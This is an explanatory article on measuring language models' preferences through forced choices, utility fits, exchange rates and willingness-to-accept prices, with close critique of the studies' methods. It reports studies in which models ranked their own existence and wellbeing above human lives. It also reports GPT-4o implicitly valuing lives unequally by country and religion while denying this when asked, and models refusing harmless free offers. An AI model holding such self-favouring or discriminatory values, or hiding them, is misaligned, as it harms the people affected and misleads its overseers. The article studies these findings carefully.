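# Measuring what language models value by asking them to choose: utilities, exchange rates and willingness to accept

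## What is measured when a language model is asked to choose?

Preference elicitation means asking someone structured questions to infer how they value things. Economists have long used it on people, especially for goods that have no market price, such as clean rivers. Researchers have recently applied the same methods to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They offer a model two outcomes, or a sum of money in return for some burden, and record what it picks. They then fit a statistical model to many such answers, which produces numbers that look like values and prices.

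In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) put questions of this kind to six models. In the prompt, the model is an assistant that makes all of a user's decisions. The user has just arrived for an appointment and can get part of the price back by agreeing to wait. The model answers yes or no to an offer, such as €10 for a two-hour wait.

One answer tells the researcher little. A yes shows that €10 was enough on that occasion, and perhaps €2 would have been enough too. So the researcher asks again at other sums, several times at each. Take some invented figures: the model says yes in 2 of 20 tries at €4, in 7 at €8, in 13 at €12 and in 18 at €16. Somewhere between €8 and €12, yes and no become equally likely. To find out where, one can fit a logistic curve,

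$$P(\text{yes} \mid m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bm)}},$$

where $m$ is the sum on offer and $a$ and $b$ take whatever values match the counts best. The curve passes one half where $a + bm = 0$, that is, at $m^* = -a/b$, which for these counts is €10. This is the indifference point. Cedro and colleagues located theirs with 100 sums between €0.10 and €1,000 and five tries at each. The procedure assumes that more money makes a yes more likely. If a model takes €9 and refuses €10, the curve still produces a number, but it is no longer clear what the number describes.

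### The terms

The €10 is an estimate of willingness to accept (WTA), the least a chooser would take as compensation for losing something or bearing a burden. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a chooser would give up to obtain something. If an assistant books the room with a harbour view at HK$200 extra a night but not at HK$300, its WTP for the view is between those amounts. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) infer such prices from choices between hotel rooms.

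A forced choice offers two options and allows no tie, refusal or comment. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) show a model two statements about the world, for example that it receives a pet parrot or that AIs gain the legal right to own property. They ask which it would prefer and tell it to reply with only "A" or "B". Since neither answer can express indifference, it shows up only as an even split over many repetitions. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses one prompt that allows only the letter and another that invites the model to reason first, and both count as forced choices.

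A utility is a number that stands for an outcome's place in the chooser's preferences, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If only the order matters, the utility is ordinal. For a model that prefers €20 to €10 and €10 to nothing, the utilities 5, 4 and 1 do as well as 300, 2 and 1. A cardinal utility says more, because the sizes of the gaps carry meaning and only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Rankings of sure outcomes cannot fix the gaps, but gambles can. Offer the same model €10 for certain or a coin flip between €20 and nothing. If it takes the €10, and if it values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, then

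$$U(10) > \tfrac{1}{2}U(20) + \tfrac{1}{2}U(0),$$

which rules out 300, 2 and 1 and leaves 5, 4 and 1 standing. Another source of information about gaps is how often one outcome beats another over repeated trials, and Mazeika and colleagues build their utility scale on that.

A stated preference is an answer to a hypothetical question, while a revealed preference is a choice whose consequences the chooser bears. *Eliciting a Value*, a demonstration page for economics experiments, asks visitors what a cheeseburger is worth to them right now and lists choices between the burger and various amounts of cash. In the real experiment, participants receive what they chose in one randomly drawn row, so someone who overstates the burger's worth may get a burger when they would rather have had $8.20. Their answers therefore count as revealed preferences, but the same answers would be only stated preferences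 if nothing were paid out.

Papers on language models use "stated" and "revealed" preference loosely. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) treat a model's one-letter choice between two investment portfolios as a revealed preference. By the stricter definition it is a stated preference, because no money changes hands. *Social Priors* (2026) comes closer to measuring revealed preference, since its prompt presents two writing tasks, some of them deliberately tedious, and requires the model to carry out the one it picks. It is still an open question what burden a model bears by writing something tedious.

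### One respondent, asked many times

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score, the logit, for every token it could write next, and a fixed rule converts the scores into probabilities from which the software draws at random. Buchanan and Foster point out that this rule has the same form as the logit model which economists have used since the 1970s to describe people's choices. If the answer is the letter A or the letter B, with scores $u_A$ and $u_B$, then between those two letters

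$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)/\tau}}.$$

The symbol $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that the experimenter can usually choose. With a gap of 1 between the scores, the model answers A 73% of the time at $\tau = 1$, 88% at $\tau = 0.5$, and practically always as $\tau$ approaches zero. A reported "73% prefer A" is therefore partly the experimenter's doing. The ranking does not depend on the temperature, and neither does the point at which the scores are equal and the answers split evenly, which is a good reason to report indifference points. (This is exact only for one-letter answers. When the model reasons first, the temperature also affects which reasoning it writes.)

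When a model's weights are public, researchers can compute the probability of each answer directly, as Buchanan and Foster do. With most commercial models, they have to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six commercial models a published survey on water quality and drew ten answers to each question. With ten answers, a share near one half has a standard error of about 0.15. A hundred answers would reduce it to 0.05.

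Reusens and colleagues state that each answer is a draw from a single distribution, so the variation is sampling noise and not disagreement between people with different tastes. A thousand answers come from one respondent asked a thousand times, not from a crowd. If half the people in a survey accept €10, that is the median person's price, and each of them may be quite firm about their own. The same result from a model means that the one respondent is equally likely to accept or refuse €10.

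Each call to the model also starts without memory of the last, unless the researcher pastes the earlier exchange into the prompt. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) relies on this. It describes the same odds once as a chance of success and once as a chance of not succeeding, and the model answers each version without seeing the other. A person who remembers refusing €8 can refuse €7 just to be consistent, but a model's answers in separate calls can't agree for that reason. Alexander and Kling warn that the model may instead be applying a rule of thumb it picked up in training, which would produce the same agreement.

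Training also matters because developers teach models how to talk about themselves. A model first learns to predict text from a huge general collection (pretraining), then learns to behave as an assistant from a much smaller, curated one (post-training). Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted phrases in both kinds of text for two families of open models. The sentence "I don't have personal opinions" appears 0.04 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a large pretraining collection, and about 224 times per billion in the example dialogues used for post-training. The models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than large commercial systems.

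In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) asked 115 models, many of them commercial, what creative-writing prompt they would choose purely for their own enjoyment. The models denied having preferences in 11.4% of 4,595 conversations. 101 of the models did so in a quarter of their conversations or fewer, while models in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family did so in 82 to 95%. Differences of that size between developers seem to reflect training policy more than what the models prefer. An AI judge assigned the labels, with human checks on a sample, and DeTure credits Claude, which belongs to one of the tested model families, as a co-author.

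So a model's statement that it has no preferences is weak evidence that it has none. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) argues that if training rewards a denial, the denial is no evidence that the model lacks what it denies. Šekrst applies the same rule to trained affirmations, and some developers do lean toward training these. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for example, says that encouraging certain human-like qualities in its model may be desirable, and Anthropic states that the document directly shapes how Claude behaves.

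A forced choice removes the disclaimers by forbidding comment, but the answer still reflects the model's training, and forbidding comment can itself change the answer. When Šekrst asked a small post-trained model whether it was conscious, it answered no in 23 of 25 tries. Told to answer in one word without hedging, it answered no in 15 and yes in 9. The sample is small and the question is about consciousness rather than value, but about a third of the answers changed even though the new instruction favoured neither answer.

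Finally, the model normally neither pays nor receives anything. In the waiting question, the €10 goes to a user who does not exist. Economists also worry about asking people hypothetical questions, but people at least know from experience what losing €10 is like.

### Whose choice is it?

The waiting question leaves room for three different measurements, depending on whose wait it is.

A researcher might write "You will receive €10 for waiting two hours. Do you accept?" The model is then choosing for itself, and its answer is data about the model, with no correct answer to compare it to. It is also unclear what a two-hour wait would be for a program that does nothing between calls. The parrot question from Mazeika and colleagues is of this type, and so is the choice of tasks in *Social Priors*.

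The researcher might instead ask what a typical commuter would do. This question has a right answer, which is a fact about commuters. If 70% would turn the offer down, a model that must answer yes or no should answer no, and one that can give a probability should give 30% for yes. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) scores models as forecasters by comparing their predictions with the choices people made.

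In Cedro and colleagues' version, the model acts for a user, so the right answer depends on that user's interests. For a student with a free afternoon and very little money, the right answer is probably yes, regardless of what 70% of commuters would do. For a surgeon due in the operating theatre, it is no, whether the offer is €10 or €100. The prompt often contains almost no information about the user's interests.

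The roles also differ in what counts as a mistake. People are known to choose differently depending on whether the same odds are presented as a gain or a loss. A model should reproduce this shift when predicting people's choices but not when advising them. Alexander and Kling chose the adviser's role for this reason. They argue that a person who would pay less for a bigger improvement than for a smaller one contained in it may just have lost track, but an adviser who recommends paying less has made an error. The same answer could be correct from a model predicting what a person would pay.

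Studies do not always keep the roles apart. Buchanan and Foster are interested in what a model does with somebody else's money, but their sample question asks for "the portfolio you prefer", which is wording for a model choosing for itself. Applying the answers to a client's money assumes that a model spends it as it would "its own", which may be true but needs to be tested. Reusens and colleagues are more careful. They put the model in the role of a travel assistant, say that they are not simulating people, and use human prices only as a reference for size.

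### What the numbers are for

Mazeika and colleagues want to find values that nobody intended language models to have. They argue that the danger from an AI system depends on its inclinations as well as its abilities, and that developers lack a systematic way to look for inclinations. Using forced choices over 500 outcomes, they found cases in which models ranked their own existence above human well-being. They conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense, but the choices directly establish only that many separate answers fit one scale fairly well.

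Economists tend to study these choices because people delegate decisions to models. Nobody can tell an assistant in advance how to settle every trade-off it will meet, so the model uses some default for the rest. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models were averse to risk, but to different degrees, so different models choose different portfolios from the same menu of investments. Users are unlikely to notice these defaults. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had people make a series of economic choices and then guess what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average guess was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

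However, a bad delegated choice can have causes other than the model's preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) notes that the model may infer the user's wishes wrongly, or the user may fail to put them into words. A price from an assistant prompt mixes all of these. When the prompt describes no user, the price reflects both the model's default and its guess about an average customer, and researchers cannot separate the two from the price alone.

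Researchers and firms also use models in place of survey respondents, a use in which the variation among answers matters as much as the average. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let people and five models choose their own goals in a learning game. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found a single solution and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model barely differed. A survey firm that replaced a thousand people with a thousand calls to one such model would lose most of the disagreement it wanted to measure, even if the average came out right.

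## How do A-or-B answers become utilities and exchange rates?

A series of cash offers can put a price on one burden, such as a two-hour wait, but it cannot compare a pet parrot with a legal right for AIs to own property, because neither is an amount of money. Mazeika and colleagues instead have a model compare outcomes directly, two at a time, and then use its choices to place all the outcomes on a single scale. They released the paper in February 2025 and published a fuller version later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

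### Collecting the choices

The researchers compiled 500 short statements. Some concern the model itself, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or spending three hours making an infographic on the history of mathematics. Others concern everybody, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid that devastates the Earth. The forced-choice prompt presents two of these statements as observations about the state of the world, without telling the model that it can bring about either one.

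Mazeika and colleagues give the model each pair ten times in each order, because models sometimes favour one letter. Suppose a model picks the parrot 9 times out of 10 when the parrot is option A and 7 times out of 10 when it is option B. The parrot then gets 16 of the 20 answers, or 80%. If a model always answers A, each outcome gets 10 of the 20 answers, or 50%. Mazeika and colleagues treat that as indifference, which is open to dispute. They sampled at a temperature of 1, and they report that other temperatures barely changed the average utilities of the two models they checked.

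With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, and asking about all of them would take about 2.5 million answers per model. Mazeika and colleagues instead ask about 8,965 pairs, roughly 7% of the total, which still puts each outcome into about 36 comparisons on average. Asking about every pair is feasible for a smaller set; *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compares 144 scenarios in all 10,296 pairs, ten times each.

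They choose these pairs as they go along. In the first round, each outcome meets two others picked at random, and the researchers fit provisional utilities to the answers. They then look through the pairs they have not yet asked about for those that fall both in the lowest tenth by distance between the provisional utilities and in the lowest fifth by number of comparisons so far. They put up to 500 such pairs to the model, refit, and repeat. (If too few pairs qualify, they relax both cut-offs.)

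Choosing close pairs helps the researcher estimate how far apart two utilities are. If a model picks the fall in poverty over a coffee mug 20 times out of 20, the researcher learns that the gap is large but not how large. A 13-to-7 split gives a better idea of its size. Mazeika and colleagues found that choosing pairs this way gave more accurate utilities than using the same number of random pairs.

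### The Thurstonian fit

If a model always gave the same answer to the same question and never contradicted itself, sorting the outcomes into a list would be enough. Real answers vary. A Thurstonian model handles this by treating each outcome's utility as a normal distribution (a bell curve) instead of a fixed number. The language model behaves as if, at every question, it drew one value from the curve for $x$ and one from the curve for $y$ and then picked the outcome with the higher value. Write $\mu$ for the centre of a curve and $\sigma$ for its spread. If the two draws are independent, their difference also follows a normal distribution, with mean $\mu_x - \mu_y$ and variance $\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$. The probability that $x$ wins is the probability that this difference is above zero:

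$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. It gives 50% at zero, 84% at one and 98% at two.

Take the parrot with its 80% share, and set both spreads to 1. The curve $\Phi$ reaches 0.8 at about 0.842, so

$$\mu_x - \mu_y = \sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \times 0.842 \approx 1.19.$$

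The formula can always fit one pair, because any share corresponds to some gap. A third outcome makes the model testable. Say the parrot ($x$) beats the kayak ($y$) 80% of the time and the kayak beats the mug ($z$) 80% of the time. The two gaps add up to 2.38, so the formula predicts that the parrot beats the mug in 95% of choices. If the observed share is only 60%, no three utilities with these spreads can match all three results, and the best fit misses each by a little.

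Mazeika and colleagues let the spreads vary too. A large $\sigma$ means that the model treats the outcome inconsistently, whatever the alternative. Varying the spreads makes the fit more flexible, but a share no longer corresponds to a single gap. With both spreads at 2 instead of 1, the same 80% implies a gap of 2.38. A computer program searches for the 500 centres and 500 spreads that bring the predicted shares as close as possible to the observed ones. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the same method but fixes every spread at 1. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) identifies the equal-spread version as the classical Thurstone–Mosteller model.

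The assumption that the draws are independent is doubtful for similar outcomes. Suppose how much a model values money varies a lot from one answer to the next. Its choices between a kayak and either $10 or $20 would then be erratic, but it could still pick $20 over $10 every time. If the draws were independent, spreads large enough to explain the erratic choices would also make the model often pick $10 over $20.

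### Checking the fit on new choices

With 1,000 adjustable numbers, a good match to the answers used to fit them would prove little. So Mazeika and colleagues set aside randomly chosen pairs, fit the utilities to the rest, and measure the share of held-out pairs in which the model more often picks the outcome with the higher utility. Their conference version reports 92.0% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for a simulated respondent that answers at random. In a replication with other models, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports more than 85% for each of the 28 combinations of model and subject.

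The researchers also measure how lopsided the answers are. On average, 90.3% of GPT-4o's answers to a question went to the more popular outcome, compared with 58.7% for the random respondent. (Coin flips score above 50% on this measure because 20 flips rarely split exactly ten to ten.)

These results show that GPT-4o's answers follow a stable order that also holds for questions left out of the fit. They are weaker evidence about how far apart the outcomes are in utility, because the accuracy score checks only whether the fit predicts which outcome GPT-4o picks. A fit that put all 500 outcomes in the right order but got the distances badly wrong would score as well as one that got both right. The exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues calculate depend on those distances.

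### What the scale leaves open

The formula uses only the differences between centres, so adding 10 to every $\mu$ leaves every prediction the same. Multiplying every $\mu$ and every $\sigma$ by 3 also changes nothing, because the factor cancels. Like any cardinal utility, this scale therefore has an arbitrary zero and unit, and researchers have to standardise separate fits before comparing them. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) does this for the characters it has a model play.

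A ratio of two utilities therefore means nothing by itself. If a mug has utility 1 and a car has utility 2, shifting the scale by 10 makes them 11 and 12, and the car's utility is no longer twice the mug's. Comparing differences is safer, because if the difference between mug and car is twice the difference between mug and kayak, it remains so after any shift or stretch of the scale.

To make ratios meaningful, a researcher would have to choose a zero, such as the utility of nothing changing. The prompt contains no such baseline, which Mazeika and colleagues list among their limitations. In their example, a model that believes cancer has already been cured might give a low utility to the statement that cancer has been cured, because it would take the statement to describe no change. Two models with the same values but different beliefs about the present could therefore have different utilities.

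### From utilities to exchange rates

An exchange rate avoids the arbitrary zero because it asks a different question: how much of one good has the same utility as a given amount of another? To answer it, Mazeika and colleagues create outcomes that differ in quantity, such as different numbers of people from a country being saved from a terminal illness. They fit utilities to these outcomes as before. Then they draw a curve through the utilities for each good $X$:

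$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X,$$

where $N$ is the number of units. The slope $a_X$ describes how fast utility rises with quantity, and $b_X$ is the utility of a single unit, since $\ln 1 = 0$. With a logarithm, each doubling adds the same amount of utility, so going from 1 life to 2 counts for as much as going from 100 to 200.

One unit of $X$ equals $N$ units of $Y$ when the two utilities are equal, $b_X = a_Y \ln N + b_Y$. Solving for $N$ gives

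$$N = \exp\left(\frac{b_X - b_Y}{a_Y}\right).$$

Shifting the utility scale adds the same amount to $b_X$ and $b_Y$, so their difference stays the same. Stretching it multiplies the fraction's numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the fraction stays the same too.

The exponential function makes the exchange rate very sensitive to the gap in utility. With $a_Y = 0.5$, a gap of 1.0 between the single units gives $e^2 \approx 7.4$ units of $Y$ for one of $X$, and a gap of 1.2 gives $e^{2.4} \approx 11.0$. An error of 0.2 in utility therefore raises the rate by about half, and 0.2 is not a large error when the fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3. The table starts from the choice shares, with both spreads set to 1.

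| How often one $X$ beats one $Y$ | Utility gap | Units of $Y$ per $X$ if $a_Y = 0.5$ | Units of $Y$ per $X$ if $a_Y = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 1.19 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.81 | 37.5 | 6.1 |

The slope matters as much as the gap. If the curve is flat, the model's choices respond only weakly to quantity, so it takes an enormous quantity of $Y$ to make up for a modest preference for $X$. The first version's chart of exchange rates between individuals includes a value of $6.4 \times 10^{21}$, which is better read as a sign of a nearly flat curve than as a literal exchange rate.

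Extrapolation adds to the problem. The paper's plotted curves for individuals cover 0.1 to 10 years of healthy life, but the chart of the resulting exchange rates has an axis from 0.00001 to 1,000. A rate of 1,000 means that the model values one year for one person as much as 1,000 years for another, which is far outside the plotted range.

Mazeika and colleagues drop any good whose curve has a mean squared error above 0.05. A curve just inside this cut-off typically misses the fitted utilities by about 0.22. Errors at single points partly cancel when a curve is fitted to many of them, and the curves they plot for GPT-4o follow the points closely. But the cut-off still admits goods whose exchange rates could be quite inaccurate.

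When two goods have different slopes, their exchange rate depends on the quantity one starts from. If $a_X = 1$ and $a_Y = 0.5$, with a gap of 1.0, one $X$ equals 7.4 $Y$. Starting from one $Y$ instead, the same curves make it equal to 0.37 $X$, or 2.7 $Y$ per $X$. Both rates are correct for these curves, so a single number such as "10 to 1" is a full description only if the slopes are equal. Mazeika and colleagues say that they combine the forward and backward comparisons into one reciprocal rate, but they give no formula.

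A researcher can check an exchange rate without fitting a curve. If one $X$ is worth 7.4 $Y$, the model should mostly pick one $X$ over 4 $Y$, mostly pick 14 $Y$ over one $X$, and choose each about half the time when offered one $X$ or about 7 $Y$.

### What the first experiments found

The original experiments covered 23 models, 18 with public weights and 5 commercial ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. These models were in use in 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations. Mazeika and colleagues plot the results against each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, to see how they change with ability.

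More capable models gave more consistent answers. One measure of this is how often three outcomes form a cycle, where the model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. No utility function can represent a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues report that the probability of one falls below 1% in the largest models. GPT-4o's rate seems to be higher. The conference version gives its log probability as −1.61, which is about 2.5% if the logarithm is to base 10, as on the paper's chart. On the same basis, the random respondent's rate is about 33%. Low rates are also easier to reach when the outcomes are this varied. Three drawn at random might be a kayak, a fall in world poverty and an asteroid strike, and even a very inconsistent respondent could rank those without forming a cycle.

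#### Lotteries

The lottery tests are more demanding. The researchers treat a coin flip between $100 and nothing as one more outcome, have the model compare it with others, and fit a utility to it. They compare that utility with the average of the utilities of $100 and of nothing. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of −1, the flip should have a utility of 0.

Mathematically, gaps inferred from choice frequencies need not agree with gaps inferred from gambles, even when a respondent's ranking is perfectly stable. Mazeika and colleagues found that the average error shrinks as MMLU scores rise, with a correlation of −0.91 in the first version of their paper. But the error axis of their chart starts at 0.4, so even the best models were some way from zero.

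With amounts of money, a model might pass by doing the arithmetic in the question. So the researchers also used uncertain events without stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028. The utility of that event should match the average utility of the possible winners, weighted by how likely the model thinks each one is. More capable models had smaller errors here too, though the correlation was weaker (−0.77).

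#### Lives and wellbeing

Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates from the same kind of choices. For GPT-4o, they found that about 10 lives in the United States equal 1 life in Japan. Lives in Pakistan ranked above lives in China, which ranked well above lives in the United States. By religion, the rate was roughly 10 Christian lives to 1 atheist life. The researchers note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

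Mazeika and colleagues describe GPT-4o as "willing to trade off" lives at these rates. That wording goes further than the experiment, which asked the model to compare two states of the world and never to make a trade. It also suggests more extreme choices than the rates require. If the slope were 0.5 and both spreads were 1 (illustrative values, not GPT-4o's), a rate of 10 would require a utility gap of 1.15, which corresponds to picking the Japanese life over the American one in about 79% of one-against-one choices. That lean would not show a settled policy of sacrificing ten people for one, but it would still be a real finding on a question where most people would expect an even split, and a troubling one if it carried over to decisions about medical aid.

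The unit for wellbeing is the quality-adjusted life-year, which equals one year of life in full health. GPT-4o's choices placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and another AI agent's above that of some named people, including Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin. Mazeika and colleagues call this a degree of selfishness. It is hard to know what the model was valuing, though, because a year of full health has no clear meaning for a language model. Their plot also labels the curve for GPT-4o's own wellbeing "You", which refers to a human reader in most of the text a model learns from.

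### From coherence to "value systems"

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems. Their argument starts from a theorem of decision theory: if preferences are complete (every pair has an answer, even if it is indifference) and transitive (there are no cycles), some utility function represents them. They find that the choices of capable models come close to meeting both conditions and roughly follow the rule for lotteries. They add that these value systems are more than biases repeated from the training data.

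But the theorem applies to any consistent set of answers, whatever produced them. A program that always picks the statement with more letters makes choices that contain no cycles, ties aside, and letter count is a utility function that predicts its new choices perfectly. The program ranks the asteroid strike above the kayak because that sentence is longer, not because it values asteroid strikes.

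Mazeika and colleagues can reply that a good fit is not automatic, since the random respondent's answers fit very badly. That rules out noise, but it doesn't show which orderly source produced the answers. The lottery tests would very likely rule out the letter-counting program, because adding odds to a statement makes it longer. But a model could also have learned how good or bad various news would sound to a typical writer of its training text, and answer on that basis. It could have few cycles, high accuracy on new pairs and sensible lottery values, even if the ranking played no part in what it does elsewhere. The paper also reports that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another more closely, and suggests overlapping training data as the likely cause. That finding fits this alternative at least as well as it fits the emergence of values.

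The researchers trained linear probes, simple formulas that try to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity while it reads the statement. The probes did little better than chance on a model with 1 billion parameters, but on larger models they were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. So the larger models contain information about these utilities in a fairly accessible form. A probe cannot show whether the model uses that information when choosing, and a model that had only learned what good news sounds like would contain it too. The researchers also asked open-ended questions. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, but these questions were still hypothetical.

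Whether these results show that models have a "value system" depends on how strongly one reads the term. In an appendix to the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues describe utilities as a coordinate system for whatever values an agent has, and say that for models that do not act as agents, the method tests whether any coherent utility function could account for the answers. The experiments provide good evidence that one could for the larger models. But a diagram in the same paper also lists as a finding that AIs are acquiring their own goals and values. A goal would have to guide what a model does when carrying out a task, and a ranking of 500 statements doesn't measure that.

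## How is willingness to accept measured, and what do models accept?

A price in euros or dollars avoids one weakness of the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues calculate, because it doesn't depend on the distances between fitted utilities. It also requires no extrapolation, as long as the offers range from less than the model would accept to more than enough.

Economists often collect people's answers in a price list, which has one row for each sum. On *Eliciting a Value*, visitors type in the amount at which they would switch from the cheeseburger to the cash, and the page fills in all the rows to match, so nobody can accept $4 but turn down $6. A language model usually gets each row as a separate question, so it can give inconsistent answers, and the researcher has to check for them before treating the result as a price.

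### When the formula gives a price

The indifference point, or threshold, of the logistic curve is $-a/b$, where $b$ describes how strongly the answers respond to the sum. If $a = -4$ and $b = 0.08$ per euro, the threshold is $4/0.08 = 50$ euros. But the formula also returns €50 for answers that look nothing like these:

| Curve | $a$ | $b$ | Yes at €0 | Yes at €25 | Yes at €50 | Yes at €75 | Yes at €100 |
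|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | −4 | 0.08 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Nearly flat | −0.4 | 0.008 | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Falling | 4 | −0.08 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2% |

On the steep curve, the €50 threshold can be read as a price. On the nearly flat curve, raising the offer from nothing to €100 increases acceptance only from 40% to 60%, so the sum has little effect on the answer. The threshold is also poorly determined there, since lowering $a$ by 0.1 moves it from €50 to €62.50, compared with €51.25 on the steep curve. On the falling curve, the model accepts small sums and refuses large ones, and €50 is the point at which it stops accepting. If $b$ is exactly zero, the formula divides by zero and gives no price.

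A model that gives the same answer to every offer causes a similar problem. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether a user should accept offers of $1 to $25 for a 60-minute delay to an appointment, changing only the user's country. They recorded any threshold above $25 as $25. Under two wordings of the question, Mistral-Large-3's prices averaged between $9 and $18, depending on the continent. Under a third, the recorded price was $25 for all 193 countries. This shows at most that the model would want $25 or more, if it would accept any sum at all. The researchers left this wording out when they compared the model's prices with national incomes.

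### The price of an inconvenience

Cedro and colleagues put four questions to six models, including the waiting question. In the other three, the user can walk extra kilometres to a relocated appointment, wait longer for a food delivery, or take an electric shock at some percentage of their pain tolerance. The prompts remove many obvious reasons to refuse. The waiting room has snacks, the user has no other commitments that day, and the shocks are painful but not dangerous. The hungry user has no food at home, and the shops are closed until tomorrow.

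Cedro and colleagues varied both the size of the inconvenience and the sum, and plotted the share of yes answers as heatmaps. Most of the heatmaps have a sharp boundary between refusal and acceptance, with more money needed for more inconvenience. Gemini's answers about pain were too noisy to show a clear boundary, and Mixtral refused every shock. The researchers then fitted a threshold for one size of each inconvenience, in euros:

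| Model | 60-minute wait | 5 km walk | Food 60 minutes late | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 2.57 | 2.15 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 1.64 | 4.19 | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 4.03 | 5.93 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 22.25 | 23.18 | 148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.84 | below 0.10 | above 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 8.57 | 52.47 | 4.77 |

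Claude's price for the wait is 55 times Gemini's, so the deal a user gets depends heavily on which assistant they use. The difference is not in itself an error, because the prompt contains too little information about the user to determine a right price.

Some of the pattern makes sense. Every model except Mixtral has a higher price for late food than for an equally long wait in a waiting room, which suggests that hunger adds to the price. Cedro and colleagues also note that walking 5 km takes about an hour, and say that five of the six models, all but GPT-4o, price the walk and the wait at a similar order of magnitude. The table doesn't quite support this, because GPT-4o's price for the walk is about 4 times its price for the wait, while Gemini's is about 13 times. Other prices are hard to reconcile. Claude's price for the user taking a shock at half their pain tolerance is less than half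 its price for an hour in the waiting room.

The average prices can also depend on the highest sum offered. Cedro and colleagues report an average of €252.72 for Mixtral across the four scenarios, but this counts its refusal of every shock as a price of €1,000, the highest offer. If the offers had stopped at €100, the same behaviour would have produced an average of about €28.

### Mistakes and odd offers

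In their abstract, Cedro and colleagues give the example of a model accepting €1 for a ten-hour wait. Their results section describes Llama and Gemini accepting about €1 for waits of up to five hours. The user has nothing else to do, so accepting €1 for a few minutes' wait would be defensible, but few people would want an assistant to accept that for a whole afternoon. Some models also tended to refuse sums of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting the sums around them. This is another clear error, because nothing about a user's interests could explain it. DeepSeek made this error for waiting and Llama for late food.

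Refusing €1,000 for a wait of zero minutes is harder to judge. Each of the six models turned down or undervalued an offer with no drawback in at least one scenario. When the researchers asked why, the models often replied that the offer was suspicious, and people are known to distrust free money too. A real assistant receiving such a notification might reasonably suspect a scam or a typo. The prompt also describes the money as a partial refund, so €1,000 back would imply a very expensive appointment.

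But a €1,000 refund is just as odd for a one-hour wait, and the models accepted far less for that. When Cedro and colleagues told the models to reason before answering, DeepSeek and GPT-4o stopped refusing free offers, and Llama, Mixtral and Claude refused them much less often. Reasoning should not have removed the suspicion if it were the models' considered response, so the refusals look more like quick reactions to unusual wording.

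Mixtral's refusal of every shock is easier to defend, because an assistant has good reason not to volunteer someone for a painful experiment. The yes-or-no format also doesn't let a model ask the user, which would be the sensible reply to many of these offers, so a model may answer no when it would otherwise have asked.

### The same hour in other words

Cedro and colleagues tried ten variations of the prompt for the 60-minute wait. In one, the user says hello, describes the situation in the first person and asks for help with the decision. With this prompt, GPT-4o's price fell from €5.32 to €2.49, Claude's from €11.09 to €6.74 and Mixtral's from €7.95 to €2.93. DeepSeek's rose from €1.82 to €4.41 and Gemini's from €0.20 to €1.19, while Llama's barely changed. GPT-4o's price went from about three times DeepSeek's to little more than half of it. The ratio of the highest price to the lowest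 shrank from 55 to about seven.

The new wording changes the model's role as well as the pronoun. In the original, the model makes the decision itself, while in the first-person version it advises someone who will decide. That could reasonably change the answer, but it is hard to see why it should lead some models to put a lower price on an hour of waiting and others a higher one.

These shifts are much larger than the reported error margins. Cedro and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of each threshold by refitting the curve to 2,000 random resamples of the answers. For GPT-4o's threshold of €5.32, this gives a standard deviation of €0.30, which covers only the randomness in repeated answers to one prompt. Switching to the first person moved the threshold by more than nine times that amount.

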